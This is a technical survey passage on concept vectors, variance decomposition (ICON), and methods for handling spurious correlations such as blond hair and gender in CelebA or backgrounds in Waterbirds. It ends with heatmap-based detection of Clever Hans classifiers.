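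CAVs also depend on the examples without the concept. Nicolson and colleagues computed CAVs for regular and irregular vascular structures in pictures of skin lesions, using images labelled "absent" as the negative examples for both. Although the concepts are opposites, the "regular" CAV was more similar to the "irregular" CAV than to any other, probably because both partly represented the presence of vascular structures. With random images as negative examples, the similarity disappeared, but the medical CAVs then recognized their own concepts only 50% to 65% of the time. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could give meaningful TCAV scores.

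In CelebA, neckties and beards occur almost only on men, and Erogullari and colleagues found that the CAVs for the two point in similar directions. When they added the necktie vector to faces in a diffusion autoencoder, a generative model with an encoder, the faces gained mustaches and eyeglasses as well as neckties.

### Penalizing the overlap

As a baseline, Erogullari and colleagues use vectors proportional to the usual difference of averages, which contain other attributes just as White's smile vector does. They correct all the vectors together by minimizing

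L = L_CAV + α·‖CCᵀ − I‖²

The first term, L_CAV, measures how badly the vectors fit the labelled examples. Each row of C is a CAV of length 1, so CCᵀ contains the cosine of every pair of CAVs, with ones on the diagonal. I has the same diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the second term adds up the squared cosines between different CAVs and is zero when all of them are at right angles. α sets the weight of this penalty, and analysts can penalize chosen pairs of concepts more than the rest.

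The researchers tried values of α from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰. They measured how well a vector still detected its attribute by the probability that a random face with the attribute scores higher than a random face without it. With α between 0.0001 and 1, the vectors for CelebA's 40 attributes became perpendicular and on average detected their attributes slightly better than without the penalty. Larger values made detection much worse. In another run, which began with finished CAVs, detection improved most for "pale skin" and worsened most for "young".

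Detection scores on CelebA are a flawed measure of an attribute vector because the test faces contain the same correlations as the training faces. If nearly everyone with a necktie is a man, partly encoding "male" helps a necktie vector detect neckties. Removing gender from the vector may therefore lower its score, and a high score doesn't prove that a vector is free of correlated attributes.

The editing examples are more direct evidence, but there are only a few. Faces edited with the perpendicular necktie vector gained neckties without the mustaches and eyeglasses.

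Erogullari and colleagues also ran an experiment with correlations they controlled. They printed a timestamp on 40% of CelebA's blond faces and 0.5% of the others, then trained a network to recognize blond hair, expecting it to use the timestamp. They also added a white box to 50% of the images with a timestamp and 10% of those without, so that the CAV for the timestamp would partly encode the box. As expected, the network did poorly when every test image had a timestamp. Removing the ordinary timestamp direction from its representations helped slightly on these images but lowered accuracy considerably on clean ones. When the researchers removed the perpendicular direction instead, the network did well on both. A right angle between the timestamp and box directions is plausibly correct here, because the two are separate objects pasted into the images.

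### Should related concepts be at right angles?

The penalty treats every overlap between two concepts as a mistake. Nicolson and colleagues object that some concepts are linked in the world. The sky is often blue, so in their view an analyst should not treat "blue" and "sky" as independent.

One reply is that two concepts can be separate even if they often occur together. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) accepts that distinct concepts can be statistically dependent, and proposes defining them by their orthogonal influence rather than by independence. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) gives a mathematical argument for perpendicular concept directions. If a linear classifier for one concept should give the same score whatever happens to the others, its weights must be perpendicular to every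 change that the other concepts make to the representation. Under the paper's conditions, each concept changes the representation along its own classifier's weights, so the concepts' directions must all be perpendicular to one another, however often the concepts occur together.

Networks may also separate correlated concepts on their own. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) cites experiments on toy models in which correlated features tended to occupy perpendicular dimensions. If larger networks do the same, much of the overlap between CAVs comes from the analyst's examples, and a penalty may bring the vectors closer to what the network encodes.

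An edit can change one feature without changing another even if their directions are not perpendicular. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) states that perpendicular directions are necessary for this. That holds if the same direction both changes and measures a feature, but these can be different directions. Suppose that in a two-dimensional latent space, adding (1, 0) makes a face smile and adding (0.6, 0.8) opens its mouth. The cosine between these directions is 0.6, yet adding (1, 0) leaves the mouth as it was. Projecting the mouth direction out of the smile direction gives (0.64, −0.48), which is one smile minus 0.6 of an open mouth, so adding it would also close the mouth.

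A right angle between two concept vectors also doesn't show that the concepts are unrelated. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) reports that in language models, the vectors for a mathematical concept and for its parent, the broader concept that includes it, are nearly perpendicular, much like those for two unrelated concepts.

So the angle between two concept directions is a poor test of whether they are correct. A better approach is to estimate the change that each concept makes while the others stay fixed, and accept whatever angles result. *ConceptBasis* (2026) estimates these changes by predicting the representation from all the concept labels at once. For "airplane", this controls for the sky that usually appears in the same pictures. If the effects of smiling and gender add up, as in the model of White's latent space, this regression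 recovers the smile vector even if it is not at right angles to the gender vector. However, *ConceptBasis* then trains its directions toward orthogonality to make it harder to substitute one concept for another. This could bring back the overcorrection in the example above.

The strength of the correlation also matters. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) tested how well several methods recover known concepts when pairs of them are correlated. Linear probes worked well at correlations up to 0.5 and got worse above that. By White's counts, smiling in CelebA has a correlation of about 0.52 with an open mouth and about −0.13 with "male". A probe could therefore recognize smiles well despite the gender correlation.

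### Dividing a layer's variance among all concepts

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a skin-cancer classifier relies on an artifact in the pictures, such as a visible microscope lens. If most of the auditor's pictures with a lens show melanoma, a linear probe can predict the lens from the network's representation simply because the network encodes melanoma. The probe's accuracy is then little evidence of whether the network uses the lens. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) attributes this kind of error to testing one concept at a time.

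The ICON method calculates how much of a layer's variance each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and for the outcome the network predicts. A layer's variance is the total amount by which its vectors differ between images.

ICON first applies partial least squares, a standard statistical technique. This finds two weighted sums, one of the concepts and the outcome and one of the layer's entries, that vary together as strongly as possible. It then subtracts what this pair accounts for and repeats the search until a new pair would add less than 1%.

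ICON then divides the variance explained by each pair among the original concepts, in order of weight. It assigns the concept with the largest weight all the variance that concept can explain, and each later concept only what it adds to the ones before it. In the skin-cancer example, ICON assigns the variance shared by melanoma and the lens to melanoma, and assigns almost nothing to the lens unless the layer encodes it separately. The method also reports the share that no concept explains, so all shares add up to 100%.

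Rane and colleagues tested this on ISIC 2019, a set of 25,331 skin images. They removed all pictures with a real microscope lens, trained a classifier on most of the rest, and inserted artificial lenses into the melanoma pictures of nine audit sets. The correlation between lens and melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. No training picture contained a lens, so they took the lens's correct importance in the classifier's last two layers to be zero. ICON assigned the lens less than 1% importance in all nine sets. The linear probe's estimate rose with the correlation and reached 12%. CAV scores also stayed high and varied without a clear pattern.

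These percentages are shares of the total importance that each method gave to 18 variables (nine artifacts and nine diagnoses). The average share is 5.6%, and at its worst the probe gave about twice that to an artifact the network had never learned. A network can still respond to a feature that was absent from its training data, so the true importance may not be exactly zero. But the classifier stayed the same across audit sets, so the change in the probe's figure must come from the audit set.

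A method that gave every artifact a low score would also pass this test, so Rane and colleagues trained nine more networks with lenses in 10% to 90% of the melanoma pictures. Networks trained with more lenses lost more accuracy when the lenses were absent, from 0.2 to 7.0 percentage points. ICON's score for the lens in the network's output also rose, from about zero for the clean network to 43%.

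Another test added timestamps to pictures that already had a lens, then audited a network that had learned to use the lens but had never seen a timestamp. ICON again stayed below 1%. One type of CAV gave the timestamp about 9%, and another gave it between 0.5% and 11%, depending on the audit set.

### ICON's errors on simulated data

The skin images only show whether ICON gives a low score where the answer should be zero. To measure its errors more generally, Rane and colleagues generated simple images from a pool of 100 concepts. Only 15 of the concepts affected the images, and 60 of the others were merely correlated with one of those 15. They trained 90 networks and calculated the true importance of each concept by varying it in the simulation. The error in the following table is the share of total importance that a method gave to the wrong concepts, from 0 to 1. Each row compares ICON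 with the best of seven other methods for that layer:

| Layer | ICON | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Third from last | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Second from last | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Output | 0.15 | 0.14 |

ICON misplaces between a fifth and a third of the importance in the inner layers. Its main advantage is that correlations between concepts affect it little. When the correlation between irrelevant concepts and a real cause rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that a linear probe gave to the irrelevant concepts grew 8 to 12 times, while the importance ICON gave them grew by at most 20%. ICON also needs less data. Its error stopped falling at about 250 images, whereas a standard alternative, which measures how much explained variance is lost when a concept is left out, needed about 5,000 images to do as well in the second-to-last layer.

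The simulation suits ICON's rule of assigning shared variance to the strongest concept. The 15 concepts that affect the images vary independently of one another, and every concept that is merely correlated with one of them has a true importance of zero, so the rule is nearly always right. But if a network relies on two correlated concepts, such as makeup and long hair, ICON may credit the stronger one with part of the other's effect, or miss the weaker one. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that no method can divide shared variance uniquely, and they chose this rule to reduce false alarms.

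### Brain scans, and ICON's other limits

Rane and colleagues also applied ICON to two networks that analyze brain scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study. The first network distinguished people who binge drink at least weekly from people who never do, with 60.0% accuracy where chance is 50%. ICON attributed the network's output mainly to the person's sex, while a linear probe also pointed to several health-related concepts. When the researchers retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%, so most of the original network's above-chance accuracy depended on the correlation with sex.

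The second network estimated people's age from their scans, with an average error of 2.9 years. The probe ranked employment status and sex highest after age. Both can be misleading in such an audit because, for example, older people are more likely to be retired. ICON attributed 77% of the variance in the output to age and less than 1% to all other concepts combined, and left about 22% unexplained.

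To decide between the two, the researchers tested whether the network's estimate still depended on a concept after accounting for age and the other leading candidates. It still depended on the date of the scan, reaction time and how often the person drank alcohol. ICON had ranked these three highest after age, even though it gave each of them less than half a percent. The researchers found no such dependence for employment status or sex.

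ICON assumes that a network encodes concepts linearly, so it underestimates the effect of any concept encoded nonlinearly. The rest of that effect is counted in the unexplained share, along with the effects of concepts the auditor didn't include. In the hidden layers of the skin-cancer networks, this share was about 80% or more. A large unexplained share is a sign that something may be missing, but it doesn't identify what. Because ICON works from observed correlations, Rane and colleagues recommend confirming its findings with targeted tests, as they did for the brain scans.

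### Benchmarks with the same problem

Auditors who use real photographs avoid the faults of a generator, but their audits inherit the correlations in the photographs. Hirota and colleagues found that small changes to objects and backgrounds greatly altered the measured gender bias in the collections they examined. They made these changes with simple image processing, such as blurring and black patches, because generative editing tools can introduce their own biases. In a separate test with human viewers, the changes did not affect the gender people saw.

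Hiding 10% of the objects in each picture changed the bias score of LLaVA-OneVision, a model that answers questions about images, by 20% on average. It changed the score of a version of CLIP, which matches images to descriptions, by 17%. For CLIP and similar models, the score measures how unequal the numbers of men and women are among the 1,000 pictures that best match a neutral phrase such as "a photo of a doctor". Slightly blurring the backgrounds also replaced nine of one model's ten best matches for "a photo of an unkind person".

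These shifts can change which model looks fairest. On one of the collections, Qwen2-VL had the lowest bias score of the question-answering models compared, but the second highest after the researchers hid some of the objects. Someone who chose a model by its original rank might partly be choosing it for how it reacts to the objects in the pictures.

Features that reveal gender more clearly tended to cause larger shifts. The correlation was 0.31 for the question-answering models and 0.54 for CLIP and its relatives, so how clearly a feature reveals gender accounts for only about 10% of the variation in the shifts in the first group and 29% in the second. Much of the rest probably depends on the model. Black patches are also unusual in photographs, and some models may react to the patches themselves.

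The experiment shows that the bias scores depend on the surroundings, but not what a model's score would be if men and women appeared in the same surroundings. Balancing the photographs would show this for any labeled feature. But many features, such as color and background, are hard to label, and Hirota and colleagues warn that removing everything correlated with gender could also remove informative parts of the picture.

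They suggest that auditors might combine the bias score and its instability into a single number, bias × (1 + α × shift), where the shift is the average relative change in the score after such edits. In their example, a model with a bias of 0.05 and a shift of 10% is more reliably unbiased than one with a bias of 0.03 and a shift of 50%. The formula gives the first model a lower score only if α is greater than 2, so an auditor can change the ranking by choosing a different α. Reporting the two numbers separately, which is their main recommendation, avoids this.

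## Hair colour and gender: classifiers that fail on blond men

In CelebA, blond hair has a closer link with gender than smiling has, and researchers often use it to test whether a classifier relies on a confounding attribute. The target attribute is blond hair and the confounding attribute is gender. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, list the number of training images in each group:

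| | Women | Men | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond | 22,880 | 1,387 | 24,267 |
| Not blond | 71,629 | 66,874 | 138,503 |
| All | 94,509 | 68,261 | 162,770 |

About 24% of the women are blond, compared with 2% of the men. The correlation between "blond" and "male" is −0.31, which is stronger than the −0.13 between "smiling" and "male" calculated from White's counts.

Blond men make up 0.85% of the training images. A model that got every one of them wrong and everyone else right would have an average accuracy of 99.1%. Ordinary training therefore gains very little from getting blond men right, and a developer who checked only average accuracy would not notice the failure.

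Three quarters of the women in the training set are not blond, so a classifier can't identify blond people from gender alone. Gender can only affect its answer when the hair is hard to judge. The odds of being blond are about 1 to 3 for a woman and 1 to 48 for a man. To make as few mistakes as possible on hard-to-judge images, the classifier should require evidence about 15 times as strong to label a man blond as to label a woman blond. It will then misclassify many men whose hair is dark blond or badly lit.

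Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Only 180 of the 19,962 images in CelebA's test set show blond men, so a model's accuracy on this group has a standard error of about two to four percentage points. The scores of many published methods differ by less than that.

### Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested classifiers on CelebA's hair colours and built a second benchmark, Waterbirds, with the same structure. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The classifier has to distinguish waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl) from landbirds, and the background is the confounding attribute.

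In the Waterbirds training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. That leaves 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land among 4,795 images. A classifier that looked only at the background would be right 95% of the time, so background can substitute for bird type in a way that gender can't for hair colour in CelebA.

Sagawa and colleagues made the pictures themselves, so they could put half of each kind of bird on each background in both the validation and test sets. The test set contains 642 waterbirds on land. Researchers use the validation set to choose a method's settings. They note that in practice this set would probably be as skewed as the training data, which would make these choices harder.

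When trained on each benchmark with standard settings, ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network, reached an average test accuracy of 97.3% on Waterbirds and 94.8% on CelebA. Its accuracy on the worst group was 60.0% on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA.

### Group DRO

To protect the worst group, Sagawa and colleagues used group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO). It replaces the average loss with the largest group loss:

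minimize over θ: max over g of L_g(θ)

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, and L_g is the average loss over the training examples in group g. "Distributionally robust" means the model should do well on every test distribution in some set, here all mixtures of the four groups. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can't exceed the largest of them. A low loss on the worst group therefore guarantees a low loss on every mixture.

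An earlier algorithm picked out the worst group at each step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. Theirs gives each group g a weight q_g, with all weights adding up to 1, and repeats three steps:

1. Draw a training example from one of the groups and compute its loss ℓ.
2. Multiply that group's weight by exp(η·ℓ), where η is a small step size, then divide all the weights by their new sum.
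3. Adjust the network's parameters to reduce the loss on this example, in proportion to the group's weight.

Suppose all four weights start at 0.25, η is 0.1 and the loss on a blond man is 2. The weight of his group rises to 0.29 and the other three each fall to 0.24. The weight for blond men keeps growing as long as the network fails on them. Training takes less than 5% longer than usual.

At first, Group DRO made no difference on CelebA. ResNet-50 is large enough to memorize its training images, including the 1,387 blond men. Once the loss on every training image is close to zero, so is the worst group's loss, and Group DRO has nothing left to correct. But memorizing those men doesn't help the network recognize new ones.

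The remedy was regularization, which here means keeping the network from fitting the training data perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues tried two kinds. One was an ℓ2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the sum of the squared parameters to the loss, and they made it 1,000 times as strong as usual. The other was early stopping, after a single pass through the data. The table shows accuracy on CelebA's worst group:

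| | Ordinary training, training images | Ordinary training, test images | Group DRO, training images | Group DRO, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 99.9% | 41.1% | 100.0% | 41.1% |
| Strong ℓ2 penalty | 40.4% | 37.8% | 93.4% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 14.2% | 25.0% | 85.1% | 88.3% |

A regularized network can't fit every training image, so the training method determines which ones it misclassifies. Ordinary training misclassifies blond men because they hardly affect the average loss, while Group DRO fits them but loses some accuracy on the other groups. Regularization also makes accuracy on the training images a better predictor of accuracy on new ones. With the strong penalty, Group DRO correctly classified 156 of the 180 blond men in the test set, compared with 68 for ordinary training.

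Average accuracy fell from 95.8% to 93.5%. That is about 460 more mistakes across the test set, even though the classifier labelled 88 more blond men correctly. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on whether the classifier's user cares more about the total number of mistakes or about whom they affect.

Even a regularized network generalizes less well from a small group. On Waterbirds, accuracy was 15.4 percentage points lower on test images than on training images in the smallest group, and 1.0 point lower in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training images in the group and C is a constant they chose by trial. In CelebA, the added term for blond men is about seven times that for non-blond women. The change raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, but only from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

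A simpler alternative is to balance the data, as White did for his smile vector, by drawing training examples from all four groups equally often. When Sagawa and colleagues chose the best settings for each method, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 47.8% for ordinary training, 83.3% for balancing and 88.9% for Group DRO. Balancing therefore provides most of the gain, and Group DRO classifies ten more blond men correctly. But equal weights can still produce unequal losses, because some groups are harder to learn than others. On the MultiNLI text benchmark, balancing did slightly worse than ordinary training, while Group DRO still helped.

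Group DRO also tolerates imprecise group labels. Sagawa and colleagues withheld the gender labels and supplied five others: lipstick, eyeglasses, smiling, double chin and oval face. Together with hair colour, these divide the images into 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was still 78.9%. Lipstick probably accounts for most of this, since it is a good substitute for gender in CelebA. The same kind of correlation contaminated White's vectors, but it is useful here.

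### Training twice

Just Train Twice (JTT), a method from 2021, doesn't need group labels for the training images. It first trains an ordinary model briefly and collects the training images it misclassifies. It then trains a second model with more weight on those images.

This works if the first model's mistakes contain many images from the minority group. Sagawa and colleagues' results for ordinary training with early stopping allow a rough check. Their model misclassified 86% of the blond men in the training set and 8.7% of all images. Blond men would make up about 8% of the mistakes, ten times their share of the data. But more than 90% of the extra weight would go to other images, including some with ambiguous hair or wrong labels.

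Published figures for JTT's worst-group accuracy on CelebA vary. LaBonte and colleagues list 75.6%, with a standard deviation of 7.7 points between runs, while *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists 81.1%. JTT still needs group labels on the validation images, because researchers choose its settings by worst-group accuracy.

### Retraining the last layer

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* proposes the last-layer repair called Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR). The original version takes half of the validation set, keeps every image from the smallest group and randomly drops images from the other groups until all four are the same size. It then fits a new linear classifier on the network's representations of these images. It repeats this with ten random selections and averages the results. It uses the other half of the validation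 set to choose the regularization strength.

CelebA's validation set has 182 blond men, so each balanced selection contains only about 364 images. Yet LaBonte and colleagues list a worst-group accuracy of 89.4% for the original DFR and 87.0% for their own version, close to the 90.6% they list for Group DRO with early stopping. The network had therefore already learned to represent hair colour, but its original last layer weighted that information badly and gave gender too much influence.

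*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) reports a worst-group accuracy of only 80.7% when the balanced images used for retraining come from the training set instead. The network has already fitted those images, so it may represent the blond men in them differently from those in new images.

LaBonte and colleagues also tested how much of the improvement depends on gender labels. They retrained the last layer on held-out images balanced only by the target label, which for CelebA meant equal numbers of blond and non-blond people. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 73.7%, well below DFR's. On Waterbirds it was 92.6%, about the same as DFR's, but each kind of bird in that validation set already appears equally often on both backgrounds.

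Balancing hair colour makes the classifier more likely to predict "blond" for everyone. This helps blond men, but in the balanced data the odds of being blond are still 15 times higher for women than for men. Training the whole network as usual on this data reached 67.2%, so part of the original failure came from the rarity of blond hair rather than from its link with gender.

To reduce the link between hair colour and gender without gender labels, LaBonte and colleagues compared an ordinarily trained network with a copy saved earlier in its training. They adjusted the last layer on held-out images where the two disagreed, among which images from the worst group are more common. This raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA to 83.9%. Only those held-out images need hair-colour labels, in some cases as few as 20, but the method still uses some group labels to choose its settings.

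### Simplicity bias

One reason a network relies on a confounding attribute is simplicity bias, which means that neural networks tend to learn easy features first and to prefer them. Fazla and Hashemi (2026) observed this in a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds, in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*. Every few epochs, they recorded the network's scores for landbirds on land, using the whole picture, the bird alone and the background alone. The scores for the background settled much sooner than those for the bird.

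They also prove, for a simplified network and simplified data, that the confounding feature dominates early in training if

β_s(2α − 1) > β_c

Here β_s is the strength of the confounding feature, β_c is the strength of the target feature, and α is the share of training examples in which the two agree. In Waterbirds α is 0.95, so the background needs to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the bird for the condition to hold. If α were 0.5, it could never hold.

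The theory fits CelebA less well. Blond women and non-blond men together make up only 55% of the training images, so gender would have to be almost ten times as strong as hair colour. The theory also assumes that most examples in each class follow the pattern, but slightly more than half of the non-blond people are women. The rarity of blond men is probably a more important cause of the failure there.

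Accuracy also depends on how clearly the pictures show the target. In *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, Li and colleagues swapped the two attributes, training a network to recognize gender with hair colour as the confounder. Ordinary training reached 87.2% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 47.2% in the usual task of recognizing hair colour. The association between the labels is equally strong in both directions. Most of the difference probably arises because gender is seldom ambiguous in these photographs, so the network can usually recognize it without relying on hair colour.

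### Whitening

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show how a similar preference arises in the last layer, even when the network's representation is fixed. Suppose a linear classifier can separate the two classes perfectly. Ordinary training without a penalty then moves its weights toward the direction of the max-margin classifier, which solves

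minimize ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every example i

Here xᵢ is the representation of example i minus the average over all examples, yᵢ is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and w is the list of weights. The constraint requires every example to be on the correct side of the boundary by a fixed amount. Of the classifiers that satisfy it, the formula selects the one with the smallest weights.

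Small weights favour features that vary a lot. To see this, divide the representation into uncorrelated directions, and let λₖ be the variance along direction k. If vₖ is the weight that direction k would have after rescaling to a variance of 1, then

‖w‖² = Σ vₖ²/λₖ

Suppose the background has a variance of 25 and the bird a variance of 1. Using the background then incurs 1/25 of the weight penalty of making equal use of the bird. The classifier will tend to use the background for most examples and fit the exceptions, such as waterbirds on land, with random details of those images.

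Whitening removes this advantage by rescaling the representation so that all directions are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1. The penalty becomes Σ vₖ², which is no longer lower for high-variance features. Rescaling directions with almost no variance can greatly magnify noise, so Holstege and colleagues use adjusted variance estimates.

They first tested this on artificial data with one target feature, one confounding feature five times as large that agreed with the target 90% of the time, and many noise features. Their theorem gives the weights that the classifier approaches after whitening as the dataset and the number of noise features grow. With the values in their experiment, the target feature contributes about 46 times as much to the score as the confounding feature.

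On Waterbirds, whitening ResNet-50's representations before fitting the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points. It also helped significantly on CelebA. Standardization, which rescales each entry separately and leaves correlations between entries in place, did 23.6 points worse than whitening on Waterbirds. Whitening needs no group labels and takes little computation. It also improved DFR on Waterbirds but had no significant effect on DFR for CelebA.

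Whitening helps only if the confounding feature has high variance. On MultiNLI, it made no significant difference to an ordinary linear probe. Holstege and colleagues suggest that the confounding attribute there, negation words, may not be a simple feature. Whitening could even reduce accuracy for someone classifying the backgrounds in Waterbirds, because it would remove a useful bias toward high-variance features.

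The same reasoning may explain an odd result in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments. Group DRO needed a strong ℓ2 penalty, but with ordinary training the same penalty lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 21.3%. Holstege and colleagues show that an ℓ2 penalty also favours high-variance features in a linear classifier. A stronger penalty may therefore have made the network rely more on the background unless the loss for each group counteracted this effect.

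### Methods without group labels

Several recent methods need no group labels, even for choosing settings. Fazla and Hashemi train an ordinary model on a small part of the training set, which they select using two other models. The first concentrates on the images with the lowest loss, so it learns mainly the confounding feature, and the second learns what the first missed. On Waterbirds, the losses of these two models measure separately how difficult the background and the bird are in each image, whereas common measures of difficulty give one score that depends heavily on the background. Training on a selected 10% of Waterbirds, about 480 images, raised worst-group accuracy by 11.33 percentage points.

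*Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced NSF, a method that looks for minority examples in the representation of an ordinarily trained network. NSF calculates the average vector of each class, called its centre, and marks the images that lie closer to the other class's centre than to their own. A waterbird on land, for example, may lie closer to the landbird centre.

Li and colleagues analyze when this method works, using a model where each representation consists of a target feature of size 1, a confounding feature of size B and noise. If the two features agree in a fraction ρ of the examples, the method marks exactly the minority examples when (2ρ − 1)B² > 1. With Waterbirds' ρ of 0.95, B must be greater than about 1.05. If the confounding feature is weaker, the method marks none of the minority examples.

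Within each class, NSF next averages the marked and unmarked images separately and uses the midpoint of the two averages as the class's new centre, as in White's balancing but with guessed groups. It then rescales the entries of the representation to bring each image closer to its class's new centre, which shrinks entries that mainly encode the background. Finally, it trains a new last layer on equal numbers of marked and unmarked images, leaving out marked images that remain on the wrong side after the rescaling.

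*Let Samples Sing in Chorus* extends this approach with a method called CHORD. A background that is hard to separate in one network's representation may stand out in another's, so CHORD also searches for minority images in the representations of several other pretrained networks. It then tests each proposed split in the original representation. An image counts as a minority example only if it started closer to the wrong class's centre and moves back to its own class when CHORD shrinks the difference between the two parts of the split.

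Li and colleagues compare both methods with earlier ones, using the better of the published result and their own reproduction for each competitor:

| Method | Group labels used | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average | Waterbirds, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 47.2% | 95.6% | 72.6% |
| JTT | Validation | 81.1% | 88.0% | 86.7% |
| NSF | None | 84.3% | 88.7% | 91.1% |
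| CHORD | None | 89.1% | 90.8% | 93.1% |
| DFR | Validation | 88.3% | 91.3% | 92.9% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 88.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |

CHORD's accuracy on blond men matches that of the methods that use group labels, within the margin of error for a sample of 180, but it loses more average accuracy than Group DRO does. Compared with ordinary training, CHORD classifies about 75 more blond men correctly and makes about 960 more mistakes across the whole test set.

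The Waterbirds result is weaker evidence for CHORD's search for minority images than it looks, because CHORD retrains the last layer on the validation set, where backgrounds are already balanced within each class. LaBonte and colleagues reached 92.6% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by balancing the two kinds of bird, without searching for minority images. The same method reached only 73.7% on CelebA, so CHORD's search must account for much of its 89.1% there. When Li and colleagues replaced the splits from the other networks with random ones, CelebA accuracy fell to 75.3%.

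The problem persists in a newer type of network, the vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. When Li and colleagues trained one in the ordinary way, it had higher average accuracy on CelebA than ResNet-50, but its accuracy on the worst group was only 39.7%. CHORD raised this to 87.4%.

### When the minority group itself changes

All these scores assume that the blond men in the test set resemble those in the training set. Jo and colleagues removed every blond man with glasses from the training set, and used only blond men with glasses to represent that group in the test. The other groups stayed as they were. Worst-group accuracy fell sharply:

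| Method | Original CelebA | Blond men with glasses |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 89.3% | 59.8% |
| DFR, retrained on training images | 80.7% | 50.3% |
| Jo and colleagues' method | 90.4% | 72.1% |

CelebA has only 1,749 blond men, and even fewer with glasses, so the exact figures are uncertain, but drops of about 30 points are too large to be chance. Group DRO's average accuracy barely changed, from 92.6% to 92.4%, so anyone checking just the average would have missed these drops.

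Removing the blond men with glasses probably created a new spurious correlation, because every remaining man with glasses in the training set had non-blond hair. A network could then treat glasses on a man as evidence against blond hair, and group labels based on gender and hair colour can't reveal this. Group DRO gives the remaining blond men more weight, but it can't add the missing examples with glasses.

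Jo and colleagues extend Group DRO to allow for such changes. Their method shifts each image's representation slightly in the direction that most increases the loss, and trains the network to classify the shifted version correctly. The maximum shift is ε/√n_g, where ε is a constant and n_g is the number of training images in the group, so it is largest for the smallest groups.

In the Waterbirds version of the test, the waterbirds on land were all waterfowl in the training set and all seabirds in the test set. Group DRO unexpectedly did slightly better than on the original data, with 91.7% against 90.6%, because the benchmark wrongly labels three species of landbird as "waterbird". With the labels corrected and the minority group unchanged, Group DRO reached 94.1%, so the wrong labels had lowered its score by more than the differences between most of the leading methods on Waterbirds.

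## Source tags on horse photographs and hospital marks on scans

A confounding attribute can also be a mark that isn't part of the object in the picture, such as a credit line on a photograph or a hospital's label on an X-ray. Developers don't want a classifier to use such marks and can crop some of them out, but others cover the whole image.

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. About a fifth of its horse pictures have a source tag, a small, easily cropped line of text in a corner that credits the picture's origin. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found that one classifier relied on these tags, which are distinctive of horse pictures. The classifier used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarizes the statistics of small image patches. The researchers compared it with a neural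 network they had fine-tuned on the same photographs. Both did well on the test pictures, but those pictures have the same tags as the training pictures, so a high score was no evidence that a classifier recognized horses.

### How a heatmap assigns a prediction to pixels

Lapuschkin and colleagues exposed the tag with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a classifier's score for one picture among the picture's pixels. LRP starts from the output and works backward. At each layer, it divides a neuron's share of the score among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions:

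R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj)·R_j

Here R_j is the share assigned to neuron j, and z_ij is what neuron i contributed to neuron j. If a neuron's share is 6 and two earlier neurons contributed 2 and 1 to it, those neurons get 4 and 2. The shares in each layer, including the pixels, add up to the original score. Colouring each pixel by its share gives a heatmap.

On some horse pictures, the neural network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's heatmap highlighted the tag. To confirm this, the researchers cut out the tag, which greatly lowered the Fisher vector classifier's score for "horse" but barely changed the neural network's. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

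Researchers call such behaviour a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was responding to the questioners' facial expressions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) reports that Hans could not answer when he could not see a human face. Cutting the source tag out of a photograph is the same kind of test, since it also removes the suspected cue.

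### Clustering the heatmaps

Someone who inspects heatmaps one at a time can easily miss a pattern that affects only some of the pictures. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore sorted them automatically, with a method they call spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy):

1. Compute a heatmap for every picture of a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Group them by spectral clustering, which links similar heatmaps and looks for groups with few links between them.
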